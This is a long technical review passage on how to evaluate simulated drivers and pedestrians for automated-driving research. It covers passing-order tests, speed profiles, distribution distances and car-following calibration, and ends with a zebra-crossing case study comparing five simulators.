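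### Scoring who goes first

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, test whether a forecast gets the passing order right. As two cars cross an intersection, the line between them turns clockwise or counterclockwise, depending on which car goes first. The researchers compare the direction in the forecast with the direction in the log. To show why this test is needed, they present two forecasts with similar average FDE, only one of which has the right order.

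Their data show why an average over all vehicles can miss such errors. In nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings, they found 16,756 pairs of vehicles. Only 351 (2.1%) started on separate paths and later used the same stretch of road within six seconds of each other.

Hugenholtz and colleagues tested forecasts only up to the point where it became inevitable which car would go first. To find that point, they simulated one car accelerating and the other braking, then the reverse, and checked whether both versions avoided a collision. Over a six-second horizon, AgentFormer's most likely prediction had the right order 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a constant-velocity rule. At the last moment when either car could have gone first, AgentFormer's most likely prediction was still wrong in 9.8% of the encounters, compared with 2.4% for constant velocity.

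These percentages come from only 41 pairs of vehicles, so the ranking could easily change with more data. The results also depend on the chosen limits of 1.5 m for sharing a path and six seconds between the cars. Constant velocity unsurprisingly did well, because the car that is closer and faster usually goes first. A simulator can therefore get most passing orders right without its agents reacting to anyone.

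The paper's title refers to a second test, which checks whether a model's five predictions include every order that is still physically possible. AgentFormer left one out 69.8% of the time. This result is useful to people building planning software, which should be prepared for either order, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model behaves like people. If real drivers chose one possible order only once in a hundred encounters, a faithful simulator would usually leave it out of five rollouts too.

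### Three habits on two highways

*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether displacement error tracks human-like interaction. Root mean square error (RMSE) is closely related to displacement error, but it is the square root of the average squared distance, so large misses count for more. Srinivasan and colleagues compared three forecasting models by RMSE, then checked whether the predicted vehicles showed three habits of human drivers.

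They used the NGSIM recordings of two American highways, US 101 and the more congested I-80. They analysed 2,935 vehicles that were not in the training data, 258 of which joined from an on-ramp. Each model received three seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicted the next five, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

The models differ in how they treat other traffic. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that takes the surrounding vehicles' past paths as input. IPBT combines candidate paths and speeds, and revises its predictions if they show vehicles colliding. BIP-KM infers where each driver is heading without taking other vehicles into account.

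| | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE after 1 s | 0.57 m | 1.16 m | 0.59 m |
| RMSE after 5 s | 4.49 m | 5.62 m | 6.21 m |
| The vehicle with the lead merges first | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Changing lane to let someone merge | Very few lane changes | Partly | Partly |
| Changing lane behind a slower car, US 101 | Largely reproduced | Not reproduced | Largely reproduced |
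| Changing lane behind a slower car, I-80 | Only 1 s ahead | Only 1 s ahead | Only 1 s ahead, and worst beyond that |

#### Who merges first

For each merge, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how long the highway vehicle and the merging vehicle would take to reach the merging point at their current speeds. The difference is the merging vehicle's lead. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead always went first. All three models reproduced this pattern with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on both highways.

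BIP-KM did as well as the other models here even though it ignores other vehicles, which fits the constant-velocity result on nuScenes. Passing order is important, but where one vehicle has a clear lead, getting it right is weak evidence of whether a simulated driver responds to others.

#### Making room

The second habit is the "courtesy" lane change, the researchers' term for a highway driver moving over to let another vehicle merge. They counted a conflict if the two vehicles would reach the merging point within a second of each other, and checked whether lane changes were more frequent in conflicts. On US 101, the drivers' lane-change rate differed significantly between conflicts and other situations when measured from five seconds before the merge ($p$ = 0.037). None of the models reproduced the difference. Srinivasan, Hasan and Lin (2021) had already tested a single model in *Comparing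 merging behaviors observed in naturalistic data* and found that it reproduced merging order but not courtesy lane changes.

The human effect is uncertain, because only one of the ten comparisons, across five time windows on two highways, was significant. If there were no real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. All three models changed lanes less often than people as the window grew longer, and this finding is more reliable. CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest RMSE, predicted the fewest lane changes on both highways.

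#### Overtaking a slower car

Drivers also change lanes to avoid getting stuck behind someone. On US 101, they moved to a faster lane more often when their time to collision with the car ahead was low. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM largely reproduced this, while IPBT changed lanes at a steady rate. On I-80, where real drivers had less room to move over and changed lanes at a steadier rate, all three models did badly beyond one second.

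Srinivasan and colleagues also drew a box around each vehicle, with a 0.3 m margin on every side, and counted how often another vehicle entered it. This happened in less than 1% of cases for both drivers and models, but none of the models matched the drivers overall. CSP-LSTM did poorly on the crowded I-80, even though it had the lowest RMSE.

#### What the comparison with RMSE supports

RMSE did not predict which behaviours each model would show. The model with the lowest error matched the others on merging order, was the worst at making room and was among the better ones at overtaking. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that asking how low an average error is low enough is "fundamentally ill-posed". Three models are too few to rule out a general tendency for lower RMSE to go with better behaviour, but the results show that lower RMSE doesn't guarantee it.

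Part of the models' trouble with lane changes probably comes from the test, which used only each model's most likely prediction. If drivers in some situation change lanes 30% of the time, and a model correctly gives a lane change a probability of 30%, its most likely prediction is always to stay in lane. The test would then count no lane changes. Drawing many rollouts at random would show the model's actual rate. This matters less for merging order, where one outcome is usually much more likely than the other.

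### Which manoeuvre, and how safely

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, propose checking a driver model in two stages. The tactical stage covers which manoeuvre the simulated driver makes, such as following, changing lanes or crashing. The operational stage covers how the driver makes it, including speeds and safety margins. They separate the two because a simulated car that hits a car in the next lane may be only slightly to one side of the logged path, so the collision would look like a small error if judged by distance alone.

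Siebinga and colleagues tried this on a driver model that other researchers had used in software for automated cars. The model chooses the action with the highest reward, and it is rewarded for keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. A method called inverse reinforcement learning estimates from a recording how much a particular driver cares about each of these. Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 lane changes from drone recordings of German highways and fitted the model to each one separately, which worked for 3,279. They then ran each fitted model in the situation it had been fitted to and gave it the exact future paths of the neighbouring vehicles.

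| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The simulated drivers who stayed in lane may have behaved like people, since another person might well have waited. Counting them as wrong repeats a weakness of ADE, which treats the recorded choice as the only human one. Crashing and leaving the road are much stronger evidence that simulated drivers behave unlike people, because none of the recorded drivers did either.

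In the operational stage, even the successful lane changes were riskier than real ones. At the moment of changing lane, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for people, which corresponds to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. Researchers often use the inverse because it is zero, not infinite, when the gap isn't closing.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the model's measure of danger, which depended only on distance. Real drivers often changed lanes close to other cars. To fit this behavior, the model had to give little weight to avoiding collisions, and the simulated drivers then ran into the car ahead. The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so its failure doesn't show that inverse reinforcement learning can't produce human-like drivers.

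### Ten habits of pedestrians

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to ten documented habits of people crossing a road. The simulated pedestrian learns by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator. It receives noisy estimates of the nearest vehicles' motion, reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to start moving. The researchers let it interact with traffic and check how its behaviour changes with the situation, so it doesn't need to follow a recorded path.

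Some studies find that when two cars are both three seconds away, people are more likely to cross in front of the faster one. The faster car is farther away, at 42 m if it drives at 50 km/h, compared with 25 m at 30 km/h. A simulated pedestrian with a fixed three-second rule would treat the two cars alike. Pedestrians in the new model accept more gaps in front of faster cars, as people do. They also hesitate more in dense traffic, eventually accept a gap like one they rejected before waiting, and sometimes step out and then retreat.

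Many of these checks cover only the direction of an effect. Wang, Ebel and colleagues compared the model with people in an earlier experiment on gap acceptance and on crossing in front of a braking car. The trends matched but the exact timings did not, which they attributed partly to different starting positions and less regular vehicle speeds. They had no comparable human data for several other behaviours. A model whose pedestrians accept 10% of short gaps and 20% of long ones would pass a test of direction, even if real people accept 10% and 90%.

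### Thresholds, missing encounters and the choice of habits

Thresholds are less arbitrary when they come from human data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* divides reaction times at 0.7 seconds, a typical braking time for drivers who expect to brake, and at 1.5 seconds, which is typical for drivers taken by surprise. Comparing all the values without a threshold is even better. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) does this with PET at a real crossing, and the Waymo realism score does something similar with distances and times to collision.

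Even a full comparison of PETs can mislead if some encounters never happen in the simulation. Suppose pedestrians in the log crossed in front of a car 100 times, but simulated pedestrians in the same situations do so only 40 times because they wait for longer gaps. Comparing PETs only for the crossings leaves out the 60 cases in which the simulated pedestrian didn't cross in front of the car. Alongside the PETs, researchers should report the number of encounters and how often pedestrians waited or gave up.

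Passing order is also hard to judge when two drivers arrive at almost the same time, because either might go first. A simulator that differs from the log in one such encounter hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping encounters by the size of the lead and comparing how often the leader went first in the simulation and in the log.

Researchers also have to choose which aspects of behaviour to test. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, argue that finding out which aspects matter is a research question in its own right, and that training a model on data won't answer it. They suggest asking how far one could simplify an aspect of human behaviour before encounters with other people turned out differently. Plausible speeds and gaps may be enough for a car that only follows another,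 but Markkula and Dogar expect that merging would also require consistent goals, signals of intent and responses to other people's signals.

They acknowledge that their list is a hypothesis, and it would have to change with the purpose of the simulation. A simulated driver who never brakes late may be good enough for testing whether an automated car merges smoothly, but not for testing whether it can avoid a crash when the driver behind isn't paying attention.

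## Speed profiles: what position errors hide about how people move

When a driver brakes late, the difference from other drivers appears in speed first and in position only afterwards, because position is accumulated speed. Take a simulated agent that follows the logged path, with steps $h$ seconds apart. If its speed in step $i$ is wrong by $\varepsilon_i$, its position error after $k$ steps is

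$$e_k = h\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i.$$

Speed errors add up over time, so a simulated agent that is always slightly too fast can build up a large displacement error, while one that alternates between much too fast and much too slow can have a small one because its errors cancel.

### A slow walker and a lurching one

The logged pedestrian from the earlier examples walks at a steady 1.4 m/s. The simulated pedestrian who walks 10% too slowly is wrong by only 0.14 m/s, but his ADE over 4.8 seconds is 0.36 m. Another simulated pedestrian lurches: his speed swings between 0.9 and 1.9 m/s and back every two seconds. If he starts at his top speed, his distance from the logged pedestrian after $t$ seconds is

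$$\left|\int_0^t 0.5\cos(\pi s)\,ds\right| = \frac{0.5}{\pi}\,\lvert\sin \pi t\rvert .$$

The lurching pedestrian's position error never exceeds 0.16 m and averages 0.10 m. If he starts at his average speed instead, he gets up to 0.32 m ahead and his ADE is 0.17 m, still less than half the slow walker's. He gets a better ADE than the slow walker in both cases, even though only the lurching walk would look odd to an observer.

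Comparing speeds directly reverses the ranking. The slow walker's average speed error is 0.14 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s for the lurching walker. Acceleration, the rate at which speed changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, separate the two walkers even more clearly, since both are zero for the slow walker. The table shows what happens when the swing stays the same size but gets faster.

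| Time for one full swing of ±0.5 m/s | Largest position error | Largest acceleration | Largest jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.32 m | 0.8 m/s² | 1.2 m/s³ |
| 2 s | 0.16 m | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s³ |
| 1 s | 0.08 m | 3.1 m/s² | 19.7 m/s³ |

The more violently the pedestrian lurches, the better his displacement error becomes.

### Three ways to compare speeds

A speed profile gives an agent's speed as a function of time or of distance to a point such as a crossing. Researchers can compare profiles directly, or they can pool all the speeds and compare only how often each value occurs. They can pool accelerations and jerks in the same way.

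| Comparison | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against time | When an agent starts to brake and how long it waits | Where it does so |
| Speed against distance to a conflict point | Where it slows down and how fast it arrives | How long it stands still, because a wait of any length is one point on the curve |
| Pooled speeds, accelerations and jerks | Agents that are generally too fast, too abrupt or too smooth | When and where anything happened |

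A car stopping for a pedestrian shows what speed profiles add to position errors. The logged driver is 40 m from the stop line at 10 m/s and brakes evenly, stopping at the line after eight seconds. One simulated driver stays at 10 m/s, then brakes hard over the last 12.5 m. Another brakes almost as gently as the logged driver but stops 7.5 m short of the line.

| Driver | Braking | ADE | FDE | Speed 12.5 m before the line |
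|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 1.25 m/s² | 0 m | 0 m | 5.6 m/s |
| Brakes late | 4 m/s² | 3.0 m | 0 m | 10 m/s |
| Stops short | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m | 7.5 m | 3.9 m/s |

The two simulated drivers have the same ADE, and the one who brakes late has the lower FDE. But the pedestrian can't see what a driver intends, so she has to judge by how the car is moving. After 2.75 seconds the logged car is 17 m from the line and has slowed to 6.6 m/s, so she has good reason to think it will stop. The late braker is 12.5 m away and hasn't slowed at all. Faced with the late braker, a cautious pedestrian would wait or step back, so the encounter would go differently even though both cars stop at the same line.

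The same applies to an automated car that has to decide whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A pedestrian who slows at the kerb, hesitates, or steps out and retreats is changing speed, but she may be less than a metre from her logged position. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* found such changes at a real zebra crossing, where cars slowed gradually and pedestrians typically slowed a little before stepping out.

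A driver may also slow for a bend or for the car in front, so slowing down does not prove yielding. A better test is whether simulated drivers slow more when somebody is waiting than when the crossing is empty, and whether the difference is as large as it is for real drivers.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance both turn a comparison of pooled values into one number. For each speed $v$, let $F(v)$ be the share of logged speeds at or below $v$, and $G(v)$ the same share for simulated speeds. Then

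$$D = \max_v \lvert F(v)-G(v)\rvert, \qquad W = \int \lvert F(v)-G(v)\rvert\,dv .$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, $D$, is the largest difference between the shares of logged and simulated speeds that fall below the same speed. If 30% of logged speeds but 50% of simulated speeds are below 1 m/s, $D$ is at least 0.2. $D$ ranges from 0 to 1 and has no units. The Wasserstein distance, $W$, is the smallest average change to the simulated values that would make their distribution match the logged one. It has the same units as the values, so a $W$ of 0.1 m/s is easy to interpret.

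$D$ and $W$ can disagree badly. If every logged pedestrian walks at exactly 1.4 m/s and every simulated one at 1.45 m/s, $D$ is 1, its worst possible value, while $W$ is only 0.05 m/s. If instead 2% of simulated accelerations are an impossible 30 m/s² when they should be zero and the rest are correct, $D$ is only 0.02 but $W$ is 0.6 m/s². It makes sense to report both, and to look at the extremes separately, because safety tests depend on them.

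Software for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic usually reports a p-value, which is unreliable here because the standard calculation treats all values as independent. A person's speed is almost the same as it was a tenth of a second earlier. Resampling whole trajectories rather than single values gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

### Speed or spacing in car-following models

Researchers who model how one car follows another have long disagreed over whether to calibrate their models on speed or on spacing, the gap between the cars. To calibrate a model, they place a simulated follower behind a recorded leader and choose the settings that make it move most like the recorded follower. The leader is in the same place in the simulation and the recording, so an error in spacing is as large as the error in the follower's position. Calibrating on spacing therefore minimises an error similar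 to ADE.

*Speed or spacing?* (Punzo and Montanino, 2016) argues for measuring errors in spacing rather than speed, because the total speed error doesn't depend on when the errors occur. In one example, the measured speed on a road drops between 7:00 and 9:30. One simulation puts the same drop at 10:00 and another puts it at 13:00. Both have the same speed error, although the first is clearly closer to what happened. Adding up the speeds over time before comparing them gives the first simulation the smaller error.

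Their formula shows why. With squared errors over $N$ steps, and using the simpler of the two ways they consider to update position,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k^2 = h^2\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<i}(N-i+1)\,\varepsilon_k\varepsilon_i\right].$$

The first sum gives more weight to early speed errors, because an agent that falls behind early stays behind for longer. The second is positive when the speed errors mostly have the same sign and can be negative when they alternate, which is why the lurching walker scores so well.

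Punzo and Montanino fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to 2,037 trajectories from the I-80 highway recordings, once on speed and once on spacing. Fitting to spacing gave speed errors that were on average 9% higher than the lowest the model could achieve, while fitting to speed gave spacing errors 63% higher than the lowest. So spacing is a much safer choice if a researcher has to pick one.

This is good evidence for position errors, but it comes from a narrower setting than a learned simulator. The Intelligent Driver Model's formula is smooth, so fitting it to spacing is unlikely to produce a driver who lurches. A neural network that outputs positions doesn't have that constraint. Punzo and Montanino also point out, correctly, that a perfect fit to spacing implies a perfect fit to speed, but the lurching walker shows that a very good fit to position can come with a poor fit to speed.

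The extra weight on early errors can also be a problem. If a simulated driver is 0.5 m/s too slow for the first second of an eight-second window and then drives at the right speed, the ADE is 0.47 m. If the driver makes the same mistake in the last second, the ADE is 0.03 m. A hesitation just before the crossing could add almost nothing to the ADE simply because the recording stops there.

#### What other calibration studies found

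An earlier study, *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014), also found measures based on the gap more robust than those based on speed or acceleration, and better for distinguishing between models. Its results show how much the choice of measure can change a simulated driver. Fitting the Intelligent Driver Model to momentary accelerations gave a sluggish maximum acceleration of 0.52 m/s², while fitting it to the gap over the whole drive, using the same data, gave a fairly brisk 1.39 m/s².

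For cars with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set distance from the car ahead, *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) likewise got its best models by fitting spacing. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) still uses spacing, for much the same reason as Punzo and Montanino.

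In *Is calibration of car-following model on spacing enough for autonomous vehicles?*, Zheng, Makridis and Kouvelas (2022) warn that a model fitted only to the spacing between cars may not reproduce realistic response times or the way a small slowdown grows as it passes back through a line of cars. They propose fitting the model to several aspects of behaviour at once.

Punzo's own practice has moved in that direction. The 2016 paper warned that combining speed and spacing in one score introduces a bias. In *About calibration of car-following dynamics of automated and human-driven vehicles*, Punzo, Zheng and Montanino (2021) compared all the scores in use and found contradictions in how researchers chose them. Their guideline favours adding normalised errors in spacing, speed and acceleration. In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues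 (2026) add the errors in spacing and speed.

The case for spacing also looks weaker when the model is stochastic. In *On the calibration of stochastic car following models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had one driver follow an automated car through the same programme nine times. They fitted a stochastic model to each run, using the simulated trajectory closest to that run, then tested the fitted settings on all nine runs.

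| Fitted to | Average spacing error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 1.33 m | 0.292 m/s |
| Speed | 1.64 m | 0.282 m/s |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and they concluded that neither measure has priority. Their advice to try both and keep whichever settings do better seems sensible, but the conclusion may be too strong. Fitting to speed made the spacing error 24% worse, while fitting to spacing made the speed error only 4% worse. Punzo and Montanino found the same pattern, and nine runs by one driver are too few to rule it out.

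### What pooling and averaging lose

Pooling discards the order of the values. If a driver slows down for two seconds after passing a pedestrian instead of before reaching her, and the rest of the drive is unchanged, the pooled speeds, accelerations and jerks are the same as those of a driver who slowed in time. $D$ and $W$ are therefore both zero. The Waymo realism score is also partly insensitive to timing.

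Researchers can restore some of the missing order by comparing speeds separately for each stretch of the approach, such as 20 to 10 m from the crossing and 10 to 0 m. They can also record a few facts about each encounter: when braking began, how strong it was and the lowest speed reached. This gives every person one entry, whereas in a pool of measurements taken ten times a second, a car that waits ten seconds contributes 100 zeros and can outweigh several cars that drove through.

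Another option is the variogram score, which compares how much values at different moments differ in the simulation with how much they differ in the log. Zhou and colleagues use it in their 2026 work on scoring rules to make up for the energy score's weakness on this point.

A test that keeps measurements in time order can still miss the shape of a speed profile. In the nine-run experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because it may lose information about timing. Instead, they paired the measurements from each moment and ran a t-test on the differences. None of the 36 pairs of runs differed significantly in speed, while 31 differed in spacing, and they inferred that the driver tended to keep a similar speed rather than a similar gap. But a paired t-test only tests whether the average difference is zero. Two runs behind the same car cover almost the same distance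 in the same time, so their average speeds nearly agree even if the driver brakes and accelerates very differently.

Pooling errors across drives can also make different models look alike. In the 2026 study, Punzo and colleagues compared five versions of the Intelligent Driver Model on 109 recorded drives. Plots of each version's pooled errors looked very similar. Drive by drive, however, one version had the lowest error in at least half the drives in each of three datasets, and the highest in only three drives overall. The pooled plots didn't show this because some drives are much harder to reproduce than others, whatever the model.

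Average speed profiles can hide differences between drivers. If half of all drivers stop at a crossing and the other half pass through at 10 m/s, their average speed at the line is 5 m/s, although none of them drove at that speed. A simulator in which every driver rolls through at 5 m/s would match this average perfectly, even though no simulated driver would ever yield.

Researchers can avoid this problem by separating drivers who yielded from those who didn't before averaging, and by reporting the size of each group. Showing individual curves, or the range that contains most of them, also helps. A narrow confidence band around the average curve does not replace these, because it shows how precisely the researchers know the average but gives little information about how much people differ.

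### False acceleration from noisy tracks

Most speed and acceleration data come from positions. Software takes the difference between successive positions to get speed, and the difference between successive speeds to get acceleration. Each step magnifies measurement noise, as the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warns. If the position errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors in speed, acceleration and jerk have standard deviations of

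$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{h}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{h^2}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{20}\,\sigma}{h^3}.$$

For a position error of only 2 cm along the path, this gives:

| Time between positions | Speed error | Acceleration error | Jerk error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.07 m/s | 0.3 m/s² | 1.4 m/s³ |
| 0.1 s | 0.28 m/s | 4.9 m/s² | 89 m/s³ |

At ten positions a second, the false acceleration is stronger than the late driver's hard braking. Real errors are usually less extreme because tracking software smooths the positions, which makes consecutive errors similar.

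Noise can also make a person who is standing still appear to move. With errors of 2 cm along each axis and ten positions recorded a second, their apparent speed is 0.35 m/s on average. The FHWA notes that recordings usually overstate the distance a vehicle has travelled, and that the error is greater at low speeds. Low speeds matter most for judging whether somebody is waiting or hesitating.

If tracking errors add false acceleration to the log, simulated agents that move smoothly and naturally will seem to accelerate too little. Agents that jitter may match the log better, because their movement reproduces those errors.

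Researchers often use such data without correction. In slides from about 2014, Punzo counted 19 journal studies since 2012 that used the NGSIM highway recordings, and only five had filtered them. Punzo considers the usual smoothing methods inadequate and recommends replacing bad stretches with reconstructed ones. The reconstructed path has to cover the right distance, stay within what a car can physically do and keep a plausible gap to the car in front. Punzo and Montanino used recordings repaired this way for their 2016 comparison.

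Smoothing can make an emergency stop look like ordinary braking. For example, averaging acceleration over one second turns half a second of braking at 6 m/s² into at most 3 m/s². For a fair comparison, researchers should add errors like those in the tracking data to the simulated positions, then sample and smooth both sets of tracks in the same way. They should also check that the conclusion holds for more than one amount of smoothing.

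Lower errors after heavier averaging are not necessarily an improvement. In the 2014 calibration study, lengthening the interval between measurements from 0.1 to 5 seconds reduced the error of the acceleration-based fit from 0.45 to 0.36 m/s² but raised the error of the gap-based fit from 17% to 32%.

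## A worked case: a pedestrian and a driver at a zebra crossing

Researchers rarely use displacement error, distributions, passing orders and speed profiles to evaluate the same simulated encounters. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) uses all four to compare five simulators with recordings of pedestrians and drivers at a zebra crossing in Leeds. One simulator came first on every overall score, but none of those scores reflected its most obvious fault. The ranking of the other four depended on which score was used.

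### From 311 pedestrians to 34 encounters

The recordings come from Belle Isle Road, where pedestrians cross one lane on a zebra to a refuge in the middle of the road, then cross the other lane on a second zebra. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues tracked road users there for a week in May 2022 with pole-mounted camera sensors (*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, 2025).

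Wang, Dogar and Markkula wanted encounters in which one pedestrian and one car had nobody else to react to. They started with 311 pedestrians who were walking east and had not yet crossed the other lane. Requiring exactly one nearby car per pedestrian and one pedestrian per car left 77 pairs. In 34 of those, the pedestrian and the car were near the crossing together for at least six seconds. The researchers used the first six seconds of each encounter, which gives less than three and a half minutes of behaviour in total.

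The six-second rule probably favours slow encounters. A car at 30 mph covers the last 25 m before the crossing in 1.9 seconds, so a driver who went straight through was less likely to qualify than one who slowed or stopped.

Some of the 34 may not have been interactions. Kalantari and colleagues watched video of their own 813 candidate encounters from two crossings and removed 131 because the car went first and the pedestrian had not turned or looked towards the crossing before the car arrived. Wang, Dogar and Markkula describe no such check. The sensors also almost always recorded a couple as one pedestrian.

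### Five simulators

In four of the simulators, one program controls the pedestrian and another controls the driver, and the two learn together by trial and error in a copy of the crossing. Each earns 40 points for getting across or past the crossing, minus half a point for every second it takes, and loses 40 points for a collision. The driver also loses 30 points for driving up to the zebra while the pedestrian is close to it. Neither earns points for following a recorded path.

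The four differ in the human limits they include:

- **No constraints:** both agents know exactly where the other is and can change speed at will.
- **Visual:** each agent has only a noisy estimate of the other's position. The pedestrian's estimate gets worse when looking away from the car.
- **Motor:** the pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next, and loses points for the effort. The driver's acceleration changes gradually.
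- **Full:** both kinds of limit apply.

The researchers adjusted the strength of these limits to fit the recordings, using eight numbers in the full model. The fifth simulator uses behavioural cloning, with two small neural networks trained on the same 34 encounters. For each encounter, the researchers ran every simulator five times from the recorded starting positions and speeds.

### Three scores and three rankings

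The likelihood score adapts the Waymo challenge's method. It combines 12 features, including speeds, accelerations and the distance between the two agents, and measures how unusual the simulated values are compared with the recorded ones. Lower is better for all three scores.

| Simulator | Negative log-likelihood | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |
| Motor | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
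| Visual | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| No constraints | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |

The full model performs best by a wide margin, with an ADE 38% lower than the next best and an FDE 43% lower. Among the other models, the visual model's ADE is a metre lower than the motor model's, and even the model without constraints has a lower ADE than the motor model. The motor model does better than the visual model on both FDE and likelihood, although the difference in likelihood is tiny.

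The trajectories and average speed profiles show what the agents did:

| Simulator | When the recorded car went first | Simulated pedestrian's speed | Simulated car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Usually sent the pedestrian first | Slowed before crossing, but too slow overall | Braked slightly early, and too slow overall |
| Motor | Did well, but the car was too assertive | Slowed before crossing | Braked too early and too hard |
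| Visual | Sent the pedestrian first | Too fast throughout | Barely slowed |
| No constraints | Sent the pedestrian first | Too fast throughout | Barely slowed |
| Behavioural cloning | Generally did well | Slowed only weakly | Did not slow as real cars did |

The motor model's agents slowed down in roughly the right way and its cars sometimes went first, neither of which happened in the visual model. Pedestrians in the visual model faced no penalty for walking fast, so they hurried across and seldom had to interact with the car. For pedestrian speed, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was 0.81 for the visual model and 0.83 for the model without constraints, both close to the worst possible value of 1. A developer choosing between the visual and motor models by ADE would have picked the visual model, in which the pedestrian always crosses first.

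The motor model's early braking may explain its poor ADE. Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s and its driver brakes one second too early but otherwise matches the recorded driver. The car stops 8 m short of where it should. A pedestrian who rushes across at 2.4 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s is only 3 m ahead after three seconds. The early braking produces the larger displacement error even though the driver only mistimes a normal stop, whereas the rushing pedestrian may never have to wait for a car at all.

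The ratio of FDE to ADE fits this explanation. An error that grows steadily over many short time steps gives a ratio of about 2. The motor model's ratio is 1.7, which suggests that its error grew quickly at first and then more slowly. The visual model's ratio is 2.5, so its agents probably stayed fairly close to the recorded ones at first and diverged later.

### Slowing for the pedestrian or for the bump

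The models with motor limits differ from the others more clearly in their speed profiles than in ADE, but the profiles don't show why anybody slowed down. The real crossing is raised, so it works as a speed bump and gives drivers a reason to slow even when nobody is waiting, whereas the simulated road was flat. When the researchers added a bump, the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it.

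The simulated drivers in the full model may therefore have had a partly different reason for slowing than the real ones. If so, they would drive too fast over an empty crossing, and no comparison based on the 34 encounters could detect it. The recordings include 49,167 vehicles travelling in the same direction, most of which presumably met no pedestrian. Comparing the drivers who met no pedestrian with those in the encounters would show how much of the slowing was a response to people.

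The full model's pedestrians also tended to look towards the approaching car, while the visual model's mostly looked straight ahead or in no consistent direction. This makes sense, because a pedestrian who can't rush across safely needs to watch the traffic. But none of the scores measures gaze, and the researchers didn't compare the simulated pedestrians' gaze with where the recorded pedestrians looked.

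### Good distributions with a poor ADE

Behavioural cloning has the opposite problem to the visual model. It matched the distribution of distances between pedestrian and car well, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12. It also did fairly well on projected post-encroachment time (PET), the time that would separate the two at the crossing point if both kept moving as they were. Its statistic there was 0.25, and its negative log-likelihood of 2.57 was almost as good as the full model's 2.48.

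Behavioural cloning had the worst ADE of the five, even though it was tested on the encounters it had learned from. In one encounter, the recorded driver gave way to the pedestrian, but the simulated car drove over the crossing and stopped on the far side. In another, the simulated car stopped for a pedestrian who had already crossed.

A simulator can match pooled distributions without getting individual encounters right. Suppose the car goes first by two seconds in one recorded encounter, and the pedestrian goes first by two seconds in another. A simulator that swaps the two outcomes matches the recorded distribution of PETs exactly but gets the order wrong both times. ADE compares each encounter with its own recording, so it detects both mistakes.

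ADE was therefore a useful warning about behavioural cloning, which a developer looking only at distance and PET might have thought fairly realistic. The model's failure to reproduce the distribution of walking speeds was another warning.

### The winner usually sends the wrong person first

The full model reproduced all three kinds of encounter the researchers looked for: the car goes first, the driver gives way, or the pedestrian crosses without the driver needing to give way. But where the recorded car went first, the model usually had the pedestrian cross first. When the simulated car did go first, its driver was as aggressive as in the motor model. Behavioural cloning generally did well in these encounters, although it came last on likelihood and ADE.

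A faithful simulator would sometimes reverse who goes first, so one reversed encounter would not be a fault. On average, though, it would do so equally often in both directions, and the overall share of car-first encounters would stay the same. Wang, Dogar and Markkula mention no encounters in which the full model's driver went first but the real driver gave way, which suggests that the model's drivers give way too often.

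The points system may be part of the reason. Waiting four seconds takes only 2 points off the driver's reward for getting past the crossing, while failing to give way carries a 30-point penalty. The motor model has the same rewards, but its drivers know exactly where the pedestrian is and can tell when they have time to go. A driver with a noisy view probably does better by giving way whenever it is unsure.

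An average over all encounters can easily hide this fault. The paper's text doesn't include the number of car-first encounters among the 34. If there were six, with an ADE of 8 m, and the other 28 had an ADE of 1.8 m, the overall ADE would be 2.9 m, about what the full model achieved.

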